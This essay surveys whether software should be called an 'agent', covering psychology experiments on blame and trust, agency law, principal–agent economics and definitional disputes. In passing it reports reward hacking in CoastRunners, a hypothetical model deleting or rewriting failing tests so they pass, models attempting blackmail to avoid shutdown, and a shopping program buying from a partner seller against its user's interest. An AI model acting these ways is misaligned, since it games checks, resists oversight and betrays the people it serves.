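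McCarthy ascribed to his thermostat only the beliefs that its states could support. He said it has no opinion about the weather or about who won the battle of Waterloo, and doesn't believe that it has beliefs. This is a good answer to the charge that he was treating the thermostat as a little person. But Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a theory of mind has gone wrong if it gives a lump of metal on the wall beliefs in the same sense that people have them. He and McCarthy disagreed about what it takes for something to be a belief, though they could agree about what the thermostat will do next to a candle.

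McCarthy's careful list shows what a precise writer can mean by "belief", but most writers don't provide one. Similarly, the reply that "agent" is a technical term whose definition doesn't involve feeling shows only what a precise writer can mean by the word. In physics, a person who holds a heavy suitcase still for ten minutes does no work on it. Students find this hard to accept even though the definition is clear, because they already know what work feels like. A clear definition of "agent" likewise can't prevent readers from drawing conclusions that don't follow from it.

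Christian List gives a different reply in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which extends his account of group agents to AI systems. If companies and states can be agents, people already have a concept of an agent that isn't like a human, and an AI system can fit it too. For example, someone can say that a company wants to enter the Chinese market without believing that the company feels longing.

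There is some evidence that people separate goals from feelings when they talk about companies. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, in *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), found that people thought it natural to say that a company intends or believes something, but odd to say that it feels depressed. However, everyone knows that companies consist of people, whose beliefs and feelings are familiar. A chatbot has no members, and it can write fluently in the first person about being depressed. So people who make this distinction for companies may not make it when they talk to software. Those who deny that groups are agents will also reject the comparison.

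In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that humans would own and AI systems would run. The company could own property, which courts could take away if it broke the law, so the systems would have an incentive to obey. They expect readers to object that penalties work on humans because humans feel fear and pain. They reply that they use words such as "want" only in a "purely behaviorist sense", meaning that an agent behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular results, whether or not it feels anything.

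This avoids any claim about consciousness, but it still commits them to predicting that a system will change its behaviour to avoid losing money and computing power if the loss would make its goals harder to achieve. That is close to the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. A program that ignored penalties might be an agent in the minimal sense, but it wouldn't "want" anything in the sense the proposal requires. Critics can therefore test the behaviourist reply, which is an advantage over simply stipulating a meaning.

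### What people infer without a label

People can see moving shapes as agents even when nobody has called them that. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a "door" that opens and closes. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in terms of shapes. The others described living beings, mostly people, who chased one another, fought and escaped.

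Presumably none of the students believed that a triangle was angry. They might have used a story about people because it was the easiest way to remember the movements. The experiment shows how readily people describe movement in terms of goals, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken about what they are watching.

Freire and colleagues describe a possible evolutionary explanation for the tendency to see too many agents, proposed by Stewart Guthrie and Justin Barrett, who have studied the psychology of religion. Mistaking a bush for a predator does much less harm than mistaking a predator for a bush. For example, if running away does 1 unit of harm and an attack does 100, an animal does better to run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. An animal that runs at a 2% chance will be wrong 98 times out of 100, but will still do better than one that waits to be sure. If human ancestors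 faced similar risks, this tendency would have helped them survive. It could also limit the effect of changing the names of computer systems.

### Experiments on names and descriptions

Some experiments vary the description of a system while keeping what it does roughly the same. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), the conditions differed mainly in a single term. In the first study, 397 people answered questions about one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence". In the second, 622 people read about a system, or in one version a manager, that either assigned a worker a maintenance job or evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls.

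The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how far they trusted it, among other things. This supports the general idea behind step 2, that names influence beliefs. But "agent" wasn't one of the ten terms, so the result doesn't show which way that word would shift people's beliefs. The first study also had about 40 people for each term, so it could reliably detect a difference between two terms only if it was fairly large, around 0.6 standard deviations.

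*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whole descriptions on 954 people. The researchers invented eight pairs of similar products, such as two personal assistants or two drone systems. Each person read an anthropomorphic description of one product in the pair and a plainer description of the other, then chose which product they would trust more. The researchers varied which product got which description, so that a preference for the product wouldn't look like a preference for the wording.

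When people thought about using the products themselves, they chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51% to 49%), a difference that was not statistically significant. With nearly 5,000 choices, the margin of error is only about 1.4 percentage points, or somewhat more if we allow for each person making several choices. The study is therefore good evidence that human-like wording had little or no average effect on which of two imaginary products people said they would trust.

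Some descriptions in Inie and colleagues' experiment gave the product a more active role, with verbs such as "monitor" or "choose". People chose these descriptions 47% of the time for vehicles and drones in the first study, and 55% of the time for recommender systems and personal assistants in the second. In the first study, people had also preferred human-like descriptions of recommender systems and assistants, though the wording there was about thinking. So the kind of product seems to matter more than whether the description makes it sound like an agent.

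Blame may respond to wording differently from trust. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that gave dangerous health advice. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" and recommended a dangerous cure. In the other, a company had designed Dr. A.I., which generated the recommendation. The students then rated, from 1 to 100, how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

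The AI's average responsibility rating was 49.9 when the text presented it as an agent and 49.1 when the text presented it as an instrument. But ratings varied widely, and the margin of error on this difference is about 12 points either way, so a moderate effect is still possible. Petersen and Almor did find that students with little experience of AI held it more responsible in the agent version (p = 0.032). They also report that the agent version reduced the company's responsibility in their statistical model. But the company's average rating was higher in the agent version (72.1) than in the instrument version (69.3), so the evidence that the wording protects companies from blame is weak.

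Describing a computer system as an agent rather than a tool can lead people to hold it more responsible. The clearest evidence is *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which gave about 320 people one of two accounts of how a computer-generated artwork was made. One described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as an AI artist. People who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible by about 0.3 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about an AI artist would give the AI the higher rating about 58% of the time.

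They also held the human artist less responsible, and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, by slightly larger amounts. So the description shifted responsibility from one human to another as well as towards the machine. Critics often worry, as *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns, that people will say "the system decided" and excuse everyone else. This experiment supports part of that worry, but not the idea that all the humans involved will escape responsibility. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the word "agent", because the account of the AI artist made the system sound human in other ways.

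### Describing a system that does more

Changing what the system does can have a much larger effect. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money. In one version, the user told it to hack the accounts for money. In another, the user asked it only to make money, and it chose hacking itself. In a third, it also came up with the goal. Just over 50 people read each version and rated how much blame the AI and the user deserved, from 0 to 100.

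| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the means | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the means | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose the goal and the means | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Letting the AI choose the means raised the blame people gave it by about 26 points. Letting it choose its own goal as well made no further difference. Changing the grammar in the Dr. A.I. experiment raised the AI's average responsibility rating by less than one point on a similar scale. The stories and questions were different, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but people seem to care much more about what a system does by itself than about which verbs describe it.

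In another of their experiments, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model and an "agentic tool". People judged the tool to be more of a cause of the harm than the language model, but blame did not differ overall. The two parts had different jobs as well as different names, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the name alone.

These results support the objection in one respect. People blamed the AI a lot, although nothing in the story suggested that it could understand right and wrong. On Pettit's account of responsibility, an agent that can't judge what is at stake isn't fit to be held responsible, however freely it chooses its means. Some participants may have meant only that the AI was what went wrong, as one might blame a faulty brake. But others may well have concluded that the AI was guilty because it chose, as critics fear.

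Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) reports that perceiving more of a mind in an AI system also increased the blame it received, by about half a standard deviation in the first two studies. Those studies found no consistent change in how responsible people held the government, so here too people didn't simply shift blame from others to the machine.

How much people rely on a system may depend more on whether they think it is clever than on whether they think it has feelings. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who thought ChatGPT had more knowledge, memory and reasoning ability were more likely to take its advice. Believing it was conscious was not associated with taking more advice. The study doesn't establish that these beliefs caused people to rely on ChatGPT. If they did, warning people that "this agent has no feelings"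 would do little to stop them from trusting it too much, and telling them how often its answers are wrong would be more useful.

### The opposite mistake

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing to recognise human-like traits that an animal has. People can make a similar mistake about machines when they reject a description in terms of goals that predicts a machine's behaviour better than any other description available to them.

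In 2016, OpenAI described a program it had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

It would be an anthropomorphic mistake to assume that the program wanted what a human player wants and would therefore race to the finish. Describing it only as a neural network that turns images into steering commands is accurate but doesn't help predict what it will do, since the same description would fit a boat that won the race or one that never left the start. Saying that the program is trying to get points explains the circling without assuming that it enjoys winning. It also suggests that the designers should change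 how the game awards points and then retrain the program.

The same applies to the remark that a language model only predicts the next token. Suppose somebody asks a model with access to a company's code to make all the tests pass, and it deletes a test that keeps failing. In Freire and colleagues' preferred style, we would report that its output contained a command to delete the test. This is accurate, but it gives us no reason to expect that the model may also rewrite another test so that it always passes. We would have a reason if we said that the model was trying to get rid of the failures. This description could be wrong, for instance if the model deleted the test because it had confused two file names, and we could check by seeing what it does with other failing tests.

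Osmond and Jego come close to the opposite mistake when they write that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its permissions, its surrounding code and its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Permissions do set limits, because a program without access to a database can't read it. But a system prompt is only text for the model to process, and the model may not follow it. Osmond and Jego make the same point elsewhere in the paper about a proposal to make AI systems check their own actions against a treaty. They object that it relies on the model producing the right text and isn't a real constraint.

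Even someone who knows a system's permissions may not be able to predict how it will use them. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Anthropic in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, using emails they had permission to send. From a list of permissions, the company could have learned that its system could send an email, but not that the email might be a threat. To anticipate that, somebody would have had to ask what the system was trying to achieve and how a shutdown would affect it.

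## Is "agent" the wrong word for a computer system?

Someone can object to calling a program an agent even while accepting that nobody who does so thinks it has a mind. Critics say that software doesn't fit the word's older meanings in law, economics and biology. Within the software industry, the complaint is that people apply the word to so many kinds of program that it no longer means much.

### A person who acts for another person

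Lawyers complained about loose use of the word "agent" long before computers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes Lord Herschell, who said in 1897 that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused".

The standard summary of the American law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons, with four elements:

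- the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf;
- the agent acts subject to the principal's control;
- the agent consents to this;
- the relationship is *fiduciary*, which means that the agent must put the principal's interests first.

An estate agent who agrees to sell a house for its owner can meet all four conditions. A thermostat acts under its owner's control and for her benefit, but it has not agreed to do so.

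"Person" in this definition includes companies and governments, because they can hold rights and owe duties. It excludes animals and objects. The *Restatement*'s commentary adds that "at present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them", meaning that those persons act through the programs.

Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, defend this position with an example from the *Restatement*. A man trains his dog to fetch beer from a local shop, and he pays later. One day the dog goes without being told. The man still owes the shop for the beer because he acts through the dog, not because the dog is his agent. Courts have treated machines similarly. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, an English court held that a garage owner made a contract with a driver when the machine at the entrance issued a ticket, and the judges didn't need to ask whether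 the machine had agreed to represent the garage.

Seng and Tan also argue that present-day software has no true autonomy, because it stays within limits that people set. Their example is a move AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which commentators first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Seng and Tan argue that the program was still only following a human-defined measure of success. This argument is weaker than the one about instruments, since a clerk who follows a rule book also stays within limits that other people set. It is also unnecessary, because the *Restatement* requires an agent to be a person. Even a highly autonomous program would not qualify as an agent, whereas a child who understands the task can.

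Even so, American legislation has given "agent" a special meaning that software can satisfy. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law for the states, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start or answer a transaction without anyone reviewing it. The official commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it.

### When the software oversteps

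The choice between "agent" and "instrument" matters most when a program does something its user didn't want. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an assistant who is allowed to spend up to $100 on sending a document and spends $150. If the extra spending went beyond the assistant's authority, the assistant has to pay the $50 difference.

A program has no money, so nobody could recover the $50 from it. If the user could also refuse to pay because the program had exceeded its authority, the courier would bear the loss. Agency law would often prevent this by binding the user, as principal, if the courier had good reason to think that the program had permission. Treating the program as an instrument gives a simpler answer. The user used the program to send the document and owes the full $150, unless some other rule, such as the law on mistakes, cancels the contract.

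Air Canada has already tried to use the legal term "agent" to avoid paying a customer. In 2022, its chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a discount. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, report that the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives" and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024. Desai and Riedl fear that describing software in human terms could eventually lead courts to accept such arguments. However, a company is often liable for what its human agents tell customers, so calling the chatbot an agent wouldn't have helped the airline without the further claim that the chatbot could bear responsibility on its own.

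Some legal scholars want to treat programs as agents. Kolt points out that the *Restatement* cites only one article in support of its comment on software and none of the earlier work on the other side. John Fischer, for example, argued in 1997 that if someone uses a computer just as they would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer has argued that agency law suits AI because it already allows for agents who use their discretion and sometimes depart from their instructions. Others suggest that the case for applying agency law grows with the system's autonomy. Kolt also notes that the comment includes the words "at present", which leave room for a different rule later.

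### What agency law can still offer

Even people who deny that software can be a legal agent find agency law useful, because it deals with a problem that programmers also have. Desai and Riedl imagine somebody who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses a courier for $150, although another service would have cost $75. The legal question is whether the assistant could reasonably believe that the instruction covered this choice. Given the urgency, the assistant probably could. Programmers have the same problem when they give a system an objective, because they can't list everything it should and shouldn't do.

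But agency law also depends on things that software lacks. A human agent consents to the relationship, can fear a fine or a lawsuit, and has a duty to be loyal. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping program whose user wants an item for less than $500. The program finds it for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450, because the company that runs the program has a deal with the second seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, but the program did what the company built it to do.

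The law also protects the people agents deal with. If a buyer's agent doesn't reveal that there is a principal, the seller can hold the agent to the contract, so agents have a reason to say whom they represent. Riedl and Desai observe that computer science's standard model has no separate role for this third party. In the minimal definition, the seller is part of the environment.

Desai and Riedl therefore treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve by other means. For instance, software can't buy anything without the seller's cooperation, so the seller's systems can check an order before accepting it. Kolt is less confident that existing infrastructure is enough. He calls AI agents "not mere tools, but actors", and uses agency law to identify questions about them. If a program recruits a second program to help it, for example, must the second report problems to the human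 user, or only to the first program? Agency law has rules for human subagents, but Kolt doubts that those rules will provide complete answers.

Kolt doesn't argue that AI systems are legal agents either, so the two sides agree on more than this suggests. They disagree more about how far people can control software. Desai and Riedl write that a program has "little room to disobey" a requirement to pass on information, while Kolt cites research in which language models deceived people or withheld information. Desai and Riedl's claim is plausible for a program that copies every receipt to its user, but less so for a language model that has to decide which of a thousand facts the user would want to know.

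### Hidden effort and different aims

Economists use "agent" in two ways. Any decision-maker in a model, such as a household or a firm, is an economic agent, which is close to the minimal sense. In a *principal–agent model*, the agent acts for another party, the principal, whose interests are different, and the agent knows or does something that the principal can't observe. This second sense is wider than the legal one. Economists routinely treat company directors as agents of the shareholders, although Kolt notes that the *Restatement* denies that this is "true agency".

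Suppose a shop owner hires a salesman. Careful work raises the chance of a sale from 0.5 to 0.8, but the salesman finds it as unpleasant as losing £10. The owner sees only whether a sale takes place. On a fixed wage the salesman has no reason to be careful. With a bonus of b for each sale, careful work is worth his while if

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.5b

so the bonus must be at least £33.33.

If a program replaces the salesman, the owner still can't observe everything. The program may have compared 200 products she will never look at, and she may not be able to tell afterwards whether it compared them well. It is less obvious that the program's interests differ from hers. Most programs don't need a bonus to work carefully, because they have no aversion to effort. But a language model whose training rewarded short answers may stop checking early, as a salesman who dislikes effort might.

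Kolt cites the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who holds that any gap between the objective designers specify and the one they really have creates a principal–agent problem. This seems right as far as the mathematics goes, because the inequality requires only that the two parties rank the results differently. The agent doesn't have to be selfish or have feelings.

But the economist's usual remedy doesn't carry over to a program. Offering it £34 changes nothing unless its objective includes money. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, quoted by Kolt, write that robots "don't necessarily care about money". A developer can change the reward during training, but that changes the program's aims, whereas a bonus leaves the salesman's aims as they are and gives him a reason to serve the owner's.

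In the $450 purchase, the conflict of interest is really between the user and the company that runs the program, not between the user and the program. An economist could model that company as the agent and the program as its means of acting, without asking whether software has interests.

### Algorithmic mimicry

The biologist Johannes Jaeger objects to the word in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024), whose subtitle says that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so. He contrasts organisms with algorithms in three ways:

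- An organism makes and maintains itself, so it can have goals of its own, while somebody outside an algorithm supplies its target.
- An organism's body and its processing of information are inseparable, while engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware.
- An organism lives in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined and it has to work out what matters. An algorithm operates in a "small world" of well-defined problems.

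Jaeger concludes that algorithms can only imitate agency. He thinks the present approach to AI is extremely unlikely to produce real agency, though this leaves open whether another approach could.

His first contrast resembles the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues used to separate bacteria from thermostats. Self-maintenance is a good account of what makes something alive, but it isn't enough for action, since an oak in January maintains its cells without doing anything that most people would call an action. It isn't obvious that action requires self-maintenance either. Two warehouse robots could run the same program and load identical lorries, even if only one of them could also make and fit a replacement for every part of its body. On Jaeger's account, only that robot could be an agent. Yet its repair equipment plays no part in loading the lorry, and the explanation for why the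 heavy boxes are at the bottom is the same for both robots.

Jaeger could reply that only the self-repairing robot has anything to lose, so only it could load a lorry for its own sake. This is a good reason to think that things can go well or badly for that robot and not for the other. But people also act on goals that others have given them, as when a porter loads a lorry because the foreman told him to. The porter has his own reasons for obeying, and Jaeger would say that the robots have none. The argument is then about whether an agent needs ultimate goals of its own, and self-maintenance matters only as a possible source of them.

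"Mimicry" is also a better description of some software activities than of others. Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched. However, a program that transfers £100 between two bank accounts may imitate a clerk's understanding of the payment, but it makes a real payment.

The third contrast is harder to assess. To find out why a login page is broken, a language model must work out which of several thousand files matter, and nobody has defined that problem for it in advance. Jaeger could answer that everything the model receives and returns comes from a fixed set of tokens. But *E. coli* has only five types of receptor and can vary only how long it swims before tumbling. If having a small, fixed set of inputs and outputs meant that a system could not face a large world, then the bacterium could not face one either.

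### A word for everything on sale

Computer scientists have worried for decades that the word "agent" is overused. In their 1995 survey, Wooldridge and Jennings warned that it might become a "noise term". Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that this has now happened. She compares two recent papers from the same AI conference that have little in common except the word "agent" in their titles. One connects several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other uses reinforcement learning to train agents for tasks such as hide and seek.

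Companies also define the term differently. Bent quotes LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, as saying that an agent uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application", meaning which steps the program runs next. Anthropic requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". At a help desk, a language model might label each message "billing" or "technical", and an ordinary program might then carry out a fixed list of steps for that label. The model decides which list to run, so this system is an agent by LangChain's definition, but probably not by Anthropic's, because the model doesn't choose the steps in the list. A robot that learned hide and seek without any language model meets neither definition, although researchers in reinforcement learning have called such systems agents for decades.

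In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues also found no clear consensus on what an agent is. Their working definition covers software that can make plans that suit its context in environments that aren't fully predictable. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches, as at the help desk, decides which tools to use and how, and decides whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code. This ranking is more informative than the word "agent", because a buyer who knows a product's level knows which decisions the model will make.

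Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

- *effect on the environment*: the system's actions change its surroundings in a lasting way that others can observe;
- *goal-directed behaviour*: the system pursues objectives by planning and carrying out several steps, and adjusts to circumstances;
- *awareness of state*: the system keeps and updates a representation of its environment, which lasts from one interaction to the next.

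Systems that pass then get a rating on each of five dimensions, including how well they learn and how independently they operate.

Consider a chatbot without memory that answers questions about trains. A passenger asks when the last train to Leeds leaves, and it correctly replies that it leaves at 23.10. The passenger then asks about the one before that. The chatbot receives only the new message, so it asks what the passenger means. In the notation of the minimal definition,

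π(o₁ a₁ o₂) = π(o₂)

The right-hand side depends only on the latest message, just as the ordinary thermostat's action depends only on the latest reading. This is a valid policy, so the chatbot is an agent in the minimal sense.

The chatbot fails all three of Bent's requirements. It displays a sentence and changes nothing else, it plans no further than the current reply, and it keeps no record of the conversation. Giving it a memory would fix only the last of these. If it could also book tickets and find another route when a train was full, it would arguably meet all three.

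Other cases are less clear. A chess program that calculates each move afresh can plan many steps ahead but keep nothing between moves, because the board shows everything it needs apart from a few details such as castling rights. A strict reading of the third requirement excludes such a program. Bent counts a standard robot vacuum cleaner as an agent because it stores a map and finds its way back to its charger. She gives it the lowest rating for learning, since it can't improve with experience. Yet she excludes traditional expert systems partly because they don't learn, although learning isn't one of the three requirements.

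The first requirement is also hard to apply to text. If the train chatbot gives the wrong time and the passenger misses the last train, its reply has had a lasting effect that anyone can observe. Bent presumably wants to count only effects the system causes directly. But then a program that emails a bank clerk to request a payment counts as having a smaller effect than one that makes the payment itself, even if the clerk always makes the requested payment.

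### Is the older meaning the right one?

People who defend the word often point to its origin. Russell and Norvig note that "agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, "to do", and say that an agent is just something that acts. This origin explains why the word was a natural choice, but it doesn't determine what the word means now, since "agenda" comes from the same verb and doesn't refer to something that acts.

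Present-day usage is better evidence. Bent points out that chemists, biologists and physicists speak of chemical, biological and physical agents. A bleaching agent has no principal, no private information and no goals. So lawyers can't fairly say that computer scientists took a word that had always meant a representative.

A technical term may also differ from ordinary usage. The legal term "agent" does, and the *Restatement* says that popular usage doesn't determine who is an agent. For example, a car dealer who buys a manufacturer's cars and resells them on his own account is not the manufacturer's agent in law, even if he advertises himself as its "agent".

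This defence works well when the context makes the meaning clear. Nobody takes "agent" in "bleaching agent", or in a theorem about policies, to mean someone with duties to a client. But a program that books holidays does a job that human travel agents also do, and its maker may advertise it as acting on the customer's behalf. The word could then be read in either its technical or its legal sense, and a customer who expects the program to look for the best price has understood it in a normal way.

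The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks "agency" is the right word for what AI systems have and "intelligence" is the wrong one. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), he and J. W. Sanders counted a system as an agent if it responds to its environment, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which its state changes. They added that whether a system qualifies depends on which of its features an observer takes into account, much as Abel and colleagues later made agency depend on a reference frame.

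In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), Floridi argues that AI systems succeed at tasks without needing intelligence, just as a dishwasher gets plates clean without doing what a person at a sink does. He can therefore agree with Jaeger that software lacks an organism's understanding and still say it acts. Critics who think acting requires understanding will reject this separation, but they then need another way to describe what a program is doing when it makes a payment.

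### Other words

Anyone who wants to drop "agent" needs a replacement, and the obvious candidates would mislead people in their own ways.

| Word | What it gets right | What it would wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | a person or company answers for what it does | somebody guides each step, as with a hammer |
| Device | it needs no mind | it is a physical object, or (in Orseau and colleagues' test) it follows a rule and has no goal |
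| Controller | it measures something and acts on the result, again and again | it holds a quantity at a set level, or (in European data protection law) it is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data |
| Automation | it does work that people would otherwise do | somebody worked out its steps in advance |

"Tool" is probably the best of these in a dispute about who should pay, because it directs attention to the user and the maker. It is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know what a program will do when nobody is guiding it. "Controller" comes closest to the minimal definition but, like "agent", it already has a legal meaning that software can't satisfy.

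None of the four would work in decision theory or game theory, which need one word for people, companies and programs. Game theorists often say "player", which is fine for the prisoner's dilemma but odd for a thermostat regulating a house on its own.
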